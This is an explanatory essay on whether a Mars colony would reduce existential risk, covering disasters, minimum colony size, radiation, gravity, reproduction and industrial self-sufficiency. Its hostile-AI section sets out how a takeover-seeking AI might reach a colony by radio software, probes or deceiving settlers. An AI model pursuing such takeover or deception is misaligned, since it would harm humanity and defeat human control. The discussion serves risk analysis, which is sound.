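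Fallout is far more intense at first, but it fades. By a common rule of thumb, the dose rate drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of what it was after one hour. The soot would also damage Earth's ozone layer and let much more ultraviolet reach the ground for years, though Mars has almost no ozone layer to begin with.

A Martian colony's advantage would therefore come from its equipment and isolation, not from the Martian environment. Its people would already live behind airtight walls, with working greenhouses and power plants, and with no refugees or armies arriving from elsewhere. A group on Earth with the same equipment would find life easier, since a leak would not kill them.

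### Climate and ecological breakdown

Warming on Earth would affect a colony only indirectly, through Earth's budgets and industry, and slowly enough for the colonists to see it coming. Governments that were moving coastal cities and importing food might cut the supply flights decades before any collapse. Losing those flights would matter a great deal before the readiness date but very little afterwards.

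Climate change would kill everyone only if it made every inhabited region unliveable. Extreme warming could make parts of the tropics so hot and humid that sweating no longer cools the body and a healthy person dies within hours. Harvests could fail across whole continents. But Canada, Siberia, Patagonia and high mountains would stay cooler, and people could live there in smaller numbers. Losing pollinating insects or fertile soil would cause terrible famine, but wheat, rice and maize do not need insects to pollinate them.

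Ord's one-in-a-thousand estimate for climate change mostly reflects the chance that scientists have missed something, such as an unexpectedly strong feedback. A colony on Mars would be good protection against such a surprise. But climate damage can also lead to wars, and the colony would be exposed to the dangers of those wars.

### Engineered pandemics

A germ could reach a Mars colony only by ship. The trip takes eight and a half months, and the economical departure date comes once every 26 months. If every ship left on that date, none would be on its way about two-thirds of the time. When ships were on their way, a radio warning would overtake them in minutes, and the colony could keep the passengers in orbit until everyone had clearly recovered or died.

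The voyage is a good but imperfect quarantine. In 1969, six of the twelve men at a British base in Antarctica came down with colds after 17 weeks of complete isolation. HIV can go ten years without causing serious symptoms, and a weapon designer might want an airborne pathogen with the same delay. Anthrax spores survive for decades, so cargo could carry them. The trip to the Moon is too short to serve as a quarantine, since it takes three days and measles symptoms take about ten to appear.

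A colony's chance of surviving a pandemic depends heavily on whether the virus was released by accident. A virus that escapes from a laboratory is unlikely to reach Mars before anyone notices it. But a group that wants to kill everyone can put an infected member, or a sealed tube of the virus, on the last ship there. If the colony can make DNA to order, the attackers may only need to send a sequence and persuade or trick someone into building it.

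No known disease has come close to killing everyone. The Black Death, among the worst on record, killed a third to a half of Europe's people. To cause extinction, a pandemic would have to reach submarine crews, Antarctic bases and islands that get one boat a year. An accidental outbreak would be unlikely to spread that far, so if disease did kill everyone on Earth, someone had probably spread it deliberately and would probably have tried to infect a Mars colony too. Conditional survival, the colony's chance of surviving a disaster that kills everyone on Earth, is therefore lower than it first looks.

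The same reasoning makes the colony look better in a pandemic that kills most people and then stops spreading. In a discussion of Lankhof's essay, one commenter argued that a colony could help without being fully self-sufficient, if it could outlast the disease and make a couple of trips back to Earth. But returning settlers could catch the disease if it survived in bats or rats.

### Tyranny

A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. A colony might escape it by being too far away to police.

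Until the colony is self-sufficient, however, whoever controls the launch sites on Earth can starve it into obedience, and a government that meant to rule for ever would have good reason to keep it dependent. The colony could also produce a tyranny of its own. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has long warned that a settlement where one authority controls the oxygen is very easy to run as a dictatorship.

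Rendall warns that a colony could not seal itself off completely from bad ideas, since even the totalitarian states of the twentieth century could not stop all their citizens from listening to foreign radio broadcasts. But a free colony could also broadcast to an Earth that was not free. The risk of tyranny is then only partly correlated between Earth and the colony, and the colony might help the people still living under it.

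### Hostile AI

In December 2026 Elon Musk named natural disaster, world war and uncontrolled AI as threats that could end modern civilisation. According to Kommersant's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026), he wants to keep copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, so that a dark age would not erase it. Copies on Mars should be safe from an earthquake or a war on Earth. Uncontrolled AI is a different sort of danger, because an AI that could take over Earth might take over Mars too.

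Musk accepts part of this. "I have always known that dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars," he wrote on X in July 2026, but he argues that the difficulty of the journey reduces the danger. Expanding on his argument, Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026), an article by a seller of Tesla accessories that also publishes news, suggests that the long trips and rare launch windows would slow down a rogue AI just as they would slow down a pandemic.

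Distance would protect a colony less from an AI than from a pandemic, because a germ has to travel inside a ship, while software can travel by radio, which takes between 4 and 21 minutes to reach Mars. A colony would run its air and power on computers and would want updates for them. If the AI had to send hardware, the distance would be less of an obstacle than it is for people, since machines need no food or air on the way and every spacecraft that has landed on Mars has been a robot.

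Another difficulty is that, by Musk's own estimates, AI would take charge about a decade before a Martian colony could sustain itself. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that AI would exceed human intelligence in five years and that humans would no longer be in charge in ten (Novak, *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, 2026). Basenor gives his current estimate for a self-sustaining Martian city as more than 20 years. He may also no longer want to keep AI and Mars apart. By October he was suggesting that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, although he still had concerns about its safety (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence*, 2026).

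People disagree about whether a hostile AI would kill everyone on Earth, and the answer affects a colony's chances of survival. An AI whose goals required all available matter would have a reason to kill remote islanders and to go to Mars. An AI that attacked only those who could switch it off might spare both the islanders and the colony. A colony would be most useful in a smaller disaster, in which AI wrecked the networks that run Earth's power and trade but had no reason to go further. The colony would survive if its own computers did not share the flaw that caused the disaster.

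### Would settlement end the danger?

To add up the threats, the table multiplies Ord's estimate for each one by the chance that a colony would survive it. These chances are only illustrative, and they assume a colony that is ready now and keeps working for the whole century. The table omits tyranny because Ord does not estimate it separately.

| Threat | Ord's risk over 100 years | Assumed conditional survival | Risk removed (percentage points) |
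|---|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | 0.01% | 90% | 0.01 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Hostile AI | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |

The colony lowers the total risk from about 13.5% to about 11%. It removes almost all of the risk from the first three threats, but that risk adds up to barely 0.2%. Most of the benefit comes from pandemics, where the guess about survival is least certain. Someone who shares Fred Hoyle's belief that a collapsed civilisation can never industrialise again would put the nuclear figure much higher than Ord does, and would therefore expect a colony to help much more.

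The philosopher David Thorstad uses this to argue against a popular hope that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He calls the dangerous period the time of perils, a phrase from Carl Sagan. Humanity's chance of surviving it depends heavily on how long it lasts. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of getting through two centuries but only an 11% chance of getting through ten. In Thorstad's model, if the period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 16 more centuries like the present one. If the risk falls only to 1%, the same cut is worth 1.6 such centuries.

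Thorstad agrees that colonies would protect against asteroids and eruptions, and perhaps climate change. But people who think the risk is high mostly worry about bioterrorism and AI. He finds it hard to believe that a machine able to control all life on Earth would fail against a few Martian colonists, or that terrorists able to infect everyone on Earth could not get their germ onto a spaceship. He accepts that settlements around many stars might have years to prepare for threats from one another, but such settlements are millennia away, and the hope that colonies will end the danger requires it to fall soon. If he is right, a colony could end the window of peril, as usually defined, without removing most of the risk.

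He asks only whether settlement would reduce existential risk many times over. Even if it would not, a smaller reduction could still make settlement worthwhile.

Rendall answers that some settlements would cut themselves off, and a hostile program or dangerous idea cannot harm a settlement that does not receive it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, and others might go specifically to preserve humanity, so they would have strong reasons to refuse contact. Rendall admits that some signals would get past their controls and that a superintelligent AI might be very good at tricking people into listening. Some settlements could use their own AI to block the signals, and others might give up modern technology altogether. Only a minority would have to succeed. If each of ten settlements had an independent 20% chance of staying hidden or sealed, the chance that at least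 one did so would be 89%.

That figure depends on the word "independent", which readers who replied to Rendall's post challenged on several grounds. One pointed out that an AI trying to kill people would not need a receiver, because it could send an automated probe, which is far easier to send than a colony. Space settlements would also be easier to destroy than towns on Earth, and distance would not protect them for long, since a spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. An AI that could destroy one settlement could probably destroy all ten.

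Rendall replied that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlers at the edge of the solar system, and that settlements able to see a probe coming might have the advantage in defending themselves. The first argument is reasonable for human attackers but weaker for an AI that wants raw materials, because the settlers would be living on a source of them.

Another reader doubted that anyone could live on another planet without technology at least as good as today's. This objection rules out one of Rendall's suggestions, a return to Stone Age life, at least within the solar system. On Mars, such a community would die within minutes of its air system failing. A settlement there has to keep its computers, which hostile software could attack. It also has to be self-sufficient before it can cut off communication with Earth.

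Even when isolation protects a colony, it limits the colony's ability to help Earth. A colony that had stopped listening to Earth would not hear from the survivors of a nuclear war, and one that refused all traffic could not send them engineers or machines. The colony best able to survive a hostile AI would therefore be among the least useful to a collapsed Earth, unless it was willing to break its quarantine.

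## How many people would a colony need, and could they raise children there?

Published estimates of the smallest workable colony range from 22 people to a million, mainly because they are based on different requirements. A few hundred people may be enough to avoid harmful inbreeding, if they plan their families carefully. The number needed to do the essential work depends on how simply the settlers are willing to live. Sustaining a modern industrial economy that makes its own medicines and computer chips probably takes far more people. A self-sufficient colony needs enough people for all three. It also needs healthy children, and nobody has yet shown that any mammal can complete its life cycle away from Earth.

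### Enough people to avoid inbreeding

Everyone carries some harmful gene variants that do little damage unless a child inherits a copy from both parents. In a small closed group, couples soon share ancestors, so their children more often inherit two copies. Useful variants also disappear by chance, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. This random change, called genetic drift, is fastest in small groups.

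The speed of drift depends on the effective population size, Nₑ. This is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and equal chances of leaving children, that would drift as fast as the real one. It is usually well below the headcount, and it falls further if a few people have most of the children or one sex is scarce. With 10 fathers and 90 mothers, Nₑ is 4 × 10 × 90 ÷ 100, or 36. If the founders are unrelated, average inbreeding after G generations is

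F = 1 − (1 − 1 ÷ 2Nₑ)^G

The inbreeding coefficient, F, is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same copy in an ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins, and a group with an effective population size (Nₑ) of 50 gets close to that in six generations. Turyshev calculates that an Nₑ of 390 would keep F below 5% for 40 generations, or about a thousand years, and that an Nₑ of 1,990 would keep it below 1%, though neither percentage is a known safety limit.

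A minimum viable population is the smallest founding group with a given chance of surviving for a given time. Most genetic estimates of this number come from people planning voyages to other stars, because a starship's crew, like a colony after Earth's collapse, can expect no newcomers.

The lowest estimate is 98 founders. In *Computing the minimal crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) simulated a 6,300-year voyage on a ship with room for 500. Their program tracks each person through births, accidents and death, and a disaster kills 30% of the crew in year 2500. Women may conceive only between the ages of 32 and 40, and relatives may not have children together. Women have three children on average whenever the ship holds fewer than 450 people, and conceptions stop above that number. About half of the simulated voyages with 50 founders succeeded. All 100 voyages with 98 founders did, which is still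 compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

The birth rule mattered more than the number of founders. When Marin and Beluffi fixed the average at two children per woman, even a crew of 14,000 died out by about year 1300, because some people are infertile or die young. *HERITAGE* (Marin, 2017), an earlier test of the same program, found that a crew of 150 under fixed rules shrank to about a third of its size in 200 years. The anthropologist John Moore had proposed a crew of about that size, based on hunter-gatherer bands. But members of such bands marry into neighbouring bands, and Moore expected his travellers to return to Earth.

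Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because they leave out mutation, selection and drift. Their ban on inbreeding can keep close relatives from having children together, but everyone aboard would eventually be distant cousins. Over the voyage's roughly 175 generations, the drift formula gives an inbreeding coefficient (F) of about 18%, even with a generous effective population size (Nₑ) of 450. That is between the values for children of half-siblings and children of full siblings.

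The anthropologist Cameron Smith arrived at a figure 400 times higher. *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (Smith, 2014) considered a voyage of only 150 years, or five generations. Smith looked at the sizes that wild vertebrate populations rarely fall below, and at human breeding populations, which he puts at around 10,000. He then calculated how many people must set out for that many to arrive in good genetic health after at least one severe catastrophe. He estimated 14,000 to 44,000 and recommended 40,000, of whom 23,400 would be of breeding age. In *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?*, a report on his work, Smith says he wants "a good margin for the case of disaster".

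Marin and Beluffi estimate the fewest people who could survive under strict breeding rules, while Smith estimates how many would keep roughly the diversity of a natural population without such rules. Marin and Smith have since moved closer to agreement. *World ships* (2020), which they wrote with two colleagues, suggests villages of about 1,000 people, close to the average for early farming villages. Several would travel together so that one disaster could not kill everyone. One of the paper's simulations started separate villages of 1,000 and let them grow to nearly 6,000. Over 210 years, one village collapsed after a catastrophe left too few people of the right ages to find partners.

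The settlement of New Zealand supports the lower half of this range. Genetic studies suggest that a few hundred people settled there around 1300, and their descendants numbered roughly 100,000 when Captain Cook arrived. But the settlers did not have to produce breathable air, as a space colony would, and they could move when food ran short.

Frozen sperm and embryos could further reduce the number of settlers needed for genetic diversity, by adding genes from thousands of people who stay on Earth. Freeze-dried mouse sperm stored on the International Space Station for up to five years and ten months still produced pups after fertilisation on Earth. But a colony would also need enough people to maintain its equipment, and that number is likely to be higher.

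### Enough people to do the work

Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, assumes that a group on Mars has lost all help from Earth, perhaps because of a war. It survives if the hours of work it needs are fewer than the hours it has. Salotti lists some thirty activities, from farming and metalwork to raising babies, and estimates how long each would take a person living alone. With n settlers, the hours per person fall to

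r ÷ nᵃ

where r is the time for a lone settler and a measures how well people can share the task. Making oxygen shares well (a = 0.7), so 100 people need about a twenty-fifth of the hours each. Farming shares badly (a = 0.3), and 100 people still need a quarter of the hours each. Salotti adds up all the activities and finds that the group has enough time once it reaches 110 people. About half of their work is then social, including child care, health care and entertainment.

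Salotti seems to have miscalculated the share of time settlers have for work. He says that sleep, meals and hygiene take 41.7% of a settler's time, multiplies that by three-quarters to allow for children and the old, and treats the result, 31.25%, as the time available for work. He should have started from the other 58.3%, which gives 43.75%. With his published hours and exponents, the formula gives about 250 people using the first percentage and about 93 using the second. If energy and industry involve the least sharing he considers plausible, the second figure rises to about 270. Since he set all these values by judgement, the model can't support an estimate more precise than "somewhere in the hundreds".

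Even that depends on a very simple way of life. Salotti's settlers share one dome and filter their water through natural materials. They have no computers or robots, but they still make solar cells and spacesuits, which he admits would be hard without modern tools. He expects them to need centuries to build a modern society.

A small colony would also struggle to cover its emergencies. Turyshev points out that staffing one post around the clock takes 4.9 people, if each works 1,800 hours a year. Filling 16 such posts would take all of the roughly 80 working adults in a colony of 110, leaving nobody to grow food. Low birth rates cause a shortage of new workers later. In his example of a colony of 1,000, births fall by a quarter for five years and then recover. The total population barely changes, but twenty years later a quarter fewer people reach working age each year.

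The smallest estimate in circulation, 22 people, comes from *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023). The paper simulates a Martian mining base whose members have different skills and one of four personality types, and who lose health through accidents, shortages and stress. A base counts as stable if it keeps at least ten people for 28 years, apart from dips of up to 18 months. Bases that began with 22 people met this standard, but those that began with 26 or 38 did not. More people should not make a base less stable, and Arguello and colleagues ran the model only five times, so these differences are probably due to chance.

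Their base also depends on food from Earth. A ship comes every 78 weeks, sometimes with four new settlers, although economical launch dates are 26 months apart. The result is an estimate of how many people can staff an outpost, so it can't be used to judge whether a colony could survive after supply flights ended.

### Enough people for modern industry

A colony that makes its own antibiotics, computers and replacement reactors needs specialists to make them, and other specialists to make their tools. Musk's threshold for a self-sustaining colony is a million people, while the novelist Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining today's technology takes at least 100 million. Neither figure is based on a count of the jobs required.

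Small rich countries give some idea of how hard it would be for a colony to make everything it needs. Iceland, with nearly 400,000 people, runs power stations, hospitals and aluminium smelters but imports almost all its cars and computers. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, employs more than 40,000 people and buys from about 5,000 suppliers. A colony might need fewer than a million people, because it could use older, simpler chips and automated factories would reduce the workforce, but it might also need more, since no country of a million people makes everything it uses.

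The lower thresholds matter more for extinction than for collapse. A few hundred people living as Salotti describes could keep the species alive, but without spacecraft or advanced industry they could do little to help survivors on Earth rebuild.

*Mars Colonization*, a 2018 paper on the problems that follow a landing, cites the astronomer Chris Impey's estimate that long-term survival would require at least 5,000 people, a figure between these extremes. The table compares the main estimates.

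| Estimate | What the number is meant to secure | People | Supplies from Earth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguello and colleagues | Ten people at a mining base for 28 years | 22 | Yes, food and newcomers |
| Marin and Beluffi | A 6,300-year voyage with controlled breeding | 98 | No |
| Salotti | Enough working hours for a simple life on Mars | 110 | No, after a modest start |
| *World ships* | A village that is safe and familiar to live in | about 1,000 each | No |
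| Impey | Long-term survival of a colony | at least 5,000 | Not in the long term |
| Smith | Natural diversity after 150 years and a catastrophe | 14,000–44,000 | No |
| Musk | A self-sustaining industrial city | 1 million | No, once complete |

### Radiation

Any birth and death rates used in these estimates come from life on Earth. Radiation and weak gravity on Mars could change both.

The surface dose of about 245 millisieverts a year comes mostly from cosmic rays, fast atomic nuclei from beyond the solar system. A thin roof slightly increases the dose, because the nuclei shatter atoms in the roof and release showers of smaller particles. In the simulations Turyshev uses, 28 grams of cover per square centimetre raises the dose to 295 millisieverts a year, while 560 grams cuts it to 15 and 840 grams to 2.9.

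Turyshev chooses a design target of 10 millisieverts of radiation a year, about four times the natural dose on Earth. Meeting it takes 629 grams of shielding per square centimetre, which is roughly four metres of loose soil, or 63,000 tonnes per hectare. Giving each of 1,000 residents 25 square metres of covered space would take 157,000 tonnes, and machines that moved 100 tonnes a day would need more than four years to place it. A resident who lived under the thickest cover simulated could spend about 45 minutes a day outdoors before exceeding the target. Salotti's settlers might prefer sunlit windows, which he thinks could shorten their lives by three to five years.

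Nobody knows whether Turyshev's target of 10 millisieverts a year is safe for a family. American rules limit the dose to a radiation worker's unborn child to 5 millisieverts over the whole pregnancy, and nine months at Turyshev's target would give 7.5. Thicker cover could bring the dose under that limit, but this might not make it safe. The rules are based mainly on experience with X-rays and gamma rays, and the heavy nuclei in cosmic radiation do more damage for the same energy. Experiments on the space station can't answer the question, because Earth's magnetic field shields the station from much of the cosmic radiation.

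### Gravity

Gravity on Mars is 38% as strong as on Earth. Almost all the medical evidence on low gravity comes from weightlessness, so the effects of living in Martian gravity are largely guesswork.

The closest evidence comes from mice. In *0.33g mitigates muscle atrophy while 0.67g preserves muscle function*, Tsuji, Fujita and colleagues (2026) compared mice in orbit at several gravity levels produced by centrifuge. At 0.33 *g* the mice lost less muscle than weightless mice but still lost some. At 0.67 *g* they kept normal muscle function and the normal mix of muscle fibres. The safe level for these measures therefore lies between the two, and Mars is near the bottom of that range. An earlier experiment, *Transcriptome analysis of gravitational effects on mouse skeletal muscles under microgravity*, found that six mice kept at 1 *g* in a centrifuge for 35 days avoided the muscle changes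 seen in six weightless mice. This suggests that missing gravity caused the changes, rather than radiation or the stress of launch.

Bone may need more gravity than muscle does. After 25 days at lunar gravity, mice had nearly 30% less spongy bone in the thigh than mice on the ground. Nine of 17 astronauts had not recovered their full shin-bone density a year after returning to Earth. Other astronauts have had lasting changes in the shape of the eye, and in one group of 11, six had blood stop or flow backwards in a neck vein. Those crews were weightless for months, while settlers would live at 0.38 *g* for decades, which could prove harmless or slowly disable them.

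If it is harmful, a colony could spin. The acceleration at the rim of a rotating habitat is

a = ω²r

where ω is the rate of rotation in radians per second and r the radius. At two turns a minute, Earth-like gravity needs a radius of 224 metres. At four it needs only 56, but faster rotation makes people dizzy when they move their heads. The habitat need not be a full wheel. Turyshev calculates that two 100-tonne modules could circle each other on supports weighing less than two tonnes, before joints and safety margins.

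Settlers could also build a centrifuge on Mars. At two turns a minute, it would need a radius of about 207 metres and floors sloping at 68 degrees, because the spin pushes people outwards while Mars pulls them down. Perhaps only pregnant women and children would need to live in it. But if people need something close to 1 *g* for most of their lives, Mars loses much of its advantage over the free-floating habitats that O'Neill proposed.

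### Pregnancy and growing up

Women have conceived and given birth after spaceflight, according to *Extraterrestrial Gynecology*, a 2022 review. No one has reported a pregnancy in orbit. *The effect of space travel on human reproductive health*, a 2024 systematic review, found only 16 usable human studies, mostly of hormones, menstrual cycles and sperm. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX’s Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* (2026) calls human reproduction on another planet an untested assumption, which is correct on this evidence.

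*Sperm Motility of Mice under Simulated Microgravity and Hypergravity* describes two of the first experiments in animal reproduction in space, both of which failed. Rats mated aboard the Soviet satellite Cosmos-1129, but no pregnancy followed. On a Space Shuttle flight, none of 49 two-cell mouse embryos developed. Either the conditions of spaceflight or the difficulty of the experiments could explain these failures.

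Later results were better. For *Detrimental Effects of Microgravity on Mouse Preimplantation Development In Vitro*, Wakayama, Kawahara and colleagues (2009) fertilised mouse eggs in a machine that imitates weightlessness by constantly turning them. They moved the embryos into females and obtained 75 healthy pups, although fewer embryos survived than under normal gravity. In 2016 a Chinese satellite carried 3,400 two-cell mouse embryos, some of which grew into blastocysts, the hollow balls of cells that attach to the womb. A later experiment on the International Space Station got the same result. From these results, Ruden and Rappolee (2024) conclude in *Effects of gravity, microgravity or microgravity simulation on early mouse embryogenesis* that a mouse's first few days of development can take place in real weightlessness.

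The evidence on male fertility is mixed. *Long-term space missions' effects on the human organism*, a 2024 review, reports sperm counts 90% below normal in mice that spent 91 days in orbit, but only three of the six mice on that flight survived. In a later experiment, male mice fathered healthy pups after returning from 35 days in orbit. *A systematic review of microgravity on reproductive systems* (2026) finds that astronauts' testosterone did not change significantly during long flights but dropped on landing day.

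The most worrying result, reported in June 2026, comes from female mice that spent 42 days on the space station and were bred after they landed. The mothers were about as fertile as mice that had stayed on Earth, but their daughters and granddaughters had fewer and smaller litters, according to Live Science's *Spaceflight may harm the reproductive system of astronauts' kids and grandkids*. The granddaughters also had fewer eggs in reserve. A colony could therefore seem healthy for a generation before its population began to shrink.

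It is too early to conclude that this would happen on Mars. The mothers experienced weightlessness, a launch and a landing, any of which could have affected the eggs already in their ovaries. To separate the causes, researchers would have to repeat the study with a centrifuge group and transfer embryos between flown and unflown mothers.

Other work from 2026 covers only the earliest stages. Turyshev cites experiments in which simulated weightlessness affected how sperm find their way and how early embryos develop. Nicole McPherson, one of the biologists who ran them, says in National Geographic's *Can Humans Get Pregnant in Space?* (2026) that she first assumed people could reproduce in space and then began to doubt it. In May a Chinese capsule brought back mouse embryos that had grown on the country's space station. The team will now compare them with embryos grown on the ground, according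 to Xinhua's *Mouse embryo experiment on China's space station sheds light on life development* (2026). Shi's *Chinese scientists have bad news on having babies in space* (2026) describes the first successful attempt to turn human embryonic stem cells into germ cells, the precursors of eggs and sperm, as part of research on Chinese cargo flights.

### The stages nobody has tested

The table gives the furthest that any mammal has got at each stage in orbit.

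| Stage | Best result in orbit |
|---|---|
| Sperm storage | Mouse sperm produced pups after nearly six years |
| Conception | Rats mated, but no confirmed pregnancy |
| First days of the embryo | Mouse embryos reached the blastocyst stage |
| Attachment to the womb, growth of the placenta | Never tested |
| Later pregnancy | Rats flew for part of it and gave birth on Earth |
| Birth | Never tested |
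| Childhood | Young rats flew for 16 days in 1998 |
| Fertility of an animal conceived and raised in space | Never tested |

Nobody has tested any of these stages at Martian gravity, or any stage of human development between conception and adulthood away from Earth.

The most informative experiment for settlers would be to breed mice in a centrifuge in orbit at 0.38 *g*, let the pups grow up there, and breed those pups in turn. A second group kept at 1 *g* on the same station would have the same radiation exposure and cramped cages, so any difference would come from gravity. Mouse pregnancy lasts three weeks and the young can breed at about two months, so two generations would fit into a year.

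Turyshev proposes a larger version with six gravity levels, from weightlessness to 1 *g*. It would record lost pregnancies, the growth of the fetus and placenta, bone, balance and the fertility of the offspring. He calculates that showing two groups are the same to within half a standard deviation would take at least 69 independent animals in each group, or 828 across six gravity levels and two sexes. Because littermates resemble one another, 150 pups from litters of six may count as only about 60 independent animals. He thinks such a programme could take 10 to 20 years.

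Successful reproduction in mice would not prove that people could reproduce there too. Human pregnancy lasts 13 times as long, and a child takes many years to grow up. Before any couple tried to have a child, researchers would probably want results from a larger, longer-lived mammal, and from shielded animals exposed to the Martian mix of radiation. Even 300 human births without a serious problem would show only that the risk per birth is probably below 1%. A stable colony of 1,000 people would have about 13 births a year, so collecting that evidence from its own children would take 23 years.

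## How much industry, freight and energy would a colony need?

Besides raising healthy children, a self-sufficient colony has to make its own replacements for air that leaks out, crops that fail, pumps that wear out and medicines that expire. It also needs enough power for both its homes and its factories. Turyshev has worked out what this would take for a settlement of 1,000 people.

### The supply equation

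As an equation, Turyshev's balance for S, the usable stock of any essential material, is

dS/dt = P + I − L − C

P is what the colony produces in a year, I is what it imports, L is what it loses for good, and C is what it commits to growth. Recycling reduces L. The stock must never fall below S_min, the minimum the colony needs to keep running.

Once imports stop, a colony that uses more than it makes can last for T years:

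T = (S − S_min) ÷ (L + C − P)

In Turyshev's example, 1,000 people pass 4 tonnes of water a day through their recycling system. If it recovers 98%, they lose 29 tonnes a year, and a reserve of 200 tonnes lasts just under seven years. At 99.9%, the same reserve lasts 137 years. But recycling does not have to be perfect if the colony can mine what it loses. A plant that extracts 20 tonnes a year from local ice would maintain the supply indefinitely at any recovery rate above 98.6%.

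A colony can produce enough over a year and still have a fatal shortage in a single week. If the wastewater plant breaks down for ten days in every 35, it has 25 days to treat 35 days' water, so it needs 1.4 times the normal capacity. Some failures leave far less time to respond. In one of the town's greenhouses, the humidity would climb from 60% to 80% in about seven minutes if the condensers stopped.

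### The last one per cent

The same arithmetic applies to equipment, except that a colony needs thousands of kinds, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Turyshev points out that a factory that makes 99% of its equipment by mass can still depend completely on Earth for the last 1%, which might be electronics, seals, catalysts or ingredients for medicines. An oxygen plant, for example, is mostly tanks, pipes and frames, which a colony might make from local metal, but it stops working when its membranes, which weigh very little, wear out.

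Economists have a standard way to write this condition. Let x be a list of the colony's yearly output of each product, d a list of what it needs each year for its people and for replacing equipment, and A a table of how much of each product it uses up in making one unit of every other. The colony can keep going only if

x − Ax ≥ d

for every product on the list. A workshop that wears out 0.4 tonnes of machine tools for each tonne it makes has 0.6 tonnes left over. One that wears out 1.1 tonnes is shrinking, however hard it works. If the colony cannot make microchips at all, their entry in x is zero, and no surplus of anything else makes up for it.

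The last 1% is light enough for a colony to stockpile. Turyshev's town replaces about 1,500 tonnes of equipment a year, so the last 1% would come to about 15 tonnes a year, or 1,500 tonnes over a century, which is fifteen cargoes of 100 tonnes. Stockpiling could work for sealed microchips and perhaps for reactor fuel, since reactors large enough for the town would split only about 37 kilograms of uranium a year, though they would have to hold a good deal more than that. It would not work for most medicines, which expire within a few years, or for rubber seals that harden in storage. A stockpile might give the colony decades to learn to make the missing items, but it would have to succeed before the stock ran out.

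Cheap freight makes this problem worse. A town that can order valves cheaply has no commercial reason to build a valve factory. Turyshev notes that lower launch prices make a settlement easier to live in but weaken its incentive to become independent.

The ability to repair machines helps more than a stock of spares. Suppose the colony has 20 identical machines that each fail once in 30 years on average. Over five years without deliveries, it should expect 3.3 failures and needs eight spares to be 99% sure of having enough. If it can repair a broken machine in five weeks, it needs only one spare. The repair shop needs spares of its own, and must be included in the equation too.

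The Space Review's essayist saw some hope in 3D printers, including one by the engineer Adrian Bowyer that was meant to copy itself. It could print its own plastic parts, but its motors and circuit boards came from ordinary factories. Printers have since reached orbit, and in July 2026 the European Space Agency retrieved the fourth metal sample from a 180-kilogram printer on the International Space Station. But printers also need feedstock. In Turyshev's example, a printer that recycles its own scrap but not worn-out parts uses 1.025 kilograms of imported material for every kilogram of good parts, slightly more than if the parts were imported ready-made. If the colony also recovers 81% of the material in worn-out parts, it needs 0.215 kilograms.

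Nobody has built a small closed industrial economy on Earth either, where it should be much easier. *Space colonization and the closed material economy*, a 2023 forum post, proposes giving some settlers a few hectares of the Mojave Desert as a test. They could farm in the open air but would get no fertiliser, energy or spare parts from outside. The post argues that NASA should put automation and flexible manufacturing ahead of rockets, which makes sense if a colony is intended as insurance. A Mojave town could fail repeatedly without killing anyone, and it would show which imports are the hardest to give up.

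### A town of 1,000 people

Turyshev allows each resident 30 tonnes of equipment, not counting the soil piled on top for shielding. The equipment's lifetimes are assumptions, since no such colony exists.

| Equipment | Tonnes per resident | Lifetime (years) | Replacement per resident (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, vehicles and tools | 15 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Pressurised buildings | 4 | 50 | 0.08 |
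| Greenhouse equipment | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Power plant | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Life support, chemistry and medicine | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Cooling | 2 | 25 | 0.08 |
| Total | 30 | | 1.51 |

Population growth of 1% a year adds 0.3 tonnes, so the town has to make or import about 1.8 tonnes of equipment per resident every year, roughly the weight of a large car.

Wear also determines whether the builders ever finish. If K is the equipment in working order, P_K is what the builders add each year, and δ is the share that wears out each year, then

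dK/dt = P_K − δK

The stock stops growing when annual wear equals annual output. This happens at P_K ÷ δ, where P_K is annual output and δ is the annual wear rate, 5.03%. At 1,000 tonnes a year, the town's stock levels off at 19,900 tonnes and never reaches the 30,000-tonne target. At 3,000 tonnes a year, it reaches the target in about 13 years. Without wear, it would take 27 years at the lower rate and nine at the higher.

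The 13-year estimate depends heavily on the assumed lifetimes. It ranges from 11 years with the longest lifetimes Turyshev considers plausible to 60 with the shortest. It also excludes the time needed to get the first 3,000 tonnes of equipment on site and working. From then on, the town has to add another 3,000 tonnes every year, from its own factories or from Earth.

Without manufacturing, the town uses an average of 11.8 megawatts of electricity, or about 12 kilowatts per person. That is twice the figure for Iceland, which uses more electricity per person than any other country, mostly to smelt aluminium. Lamps for the crops take 6.7 megawatts of this and dehumidifiers another 2.1. Making all the new equipment locally raises the average to 19.5 megawatts. Varying the equipment's lifetime gives a range of 17 to 26 megawatts, and varying the energy the factories use per kilogram as well widens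 the range to 13.5 to 59.

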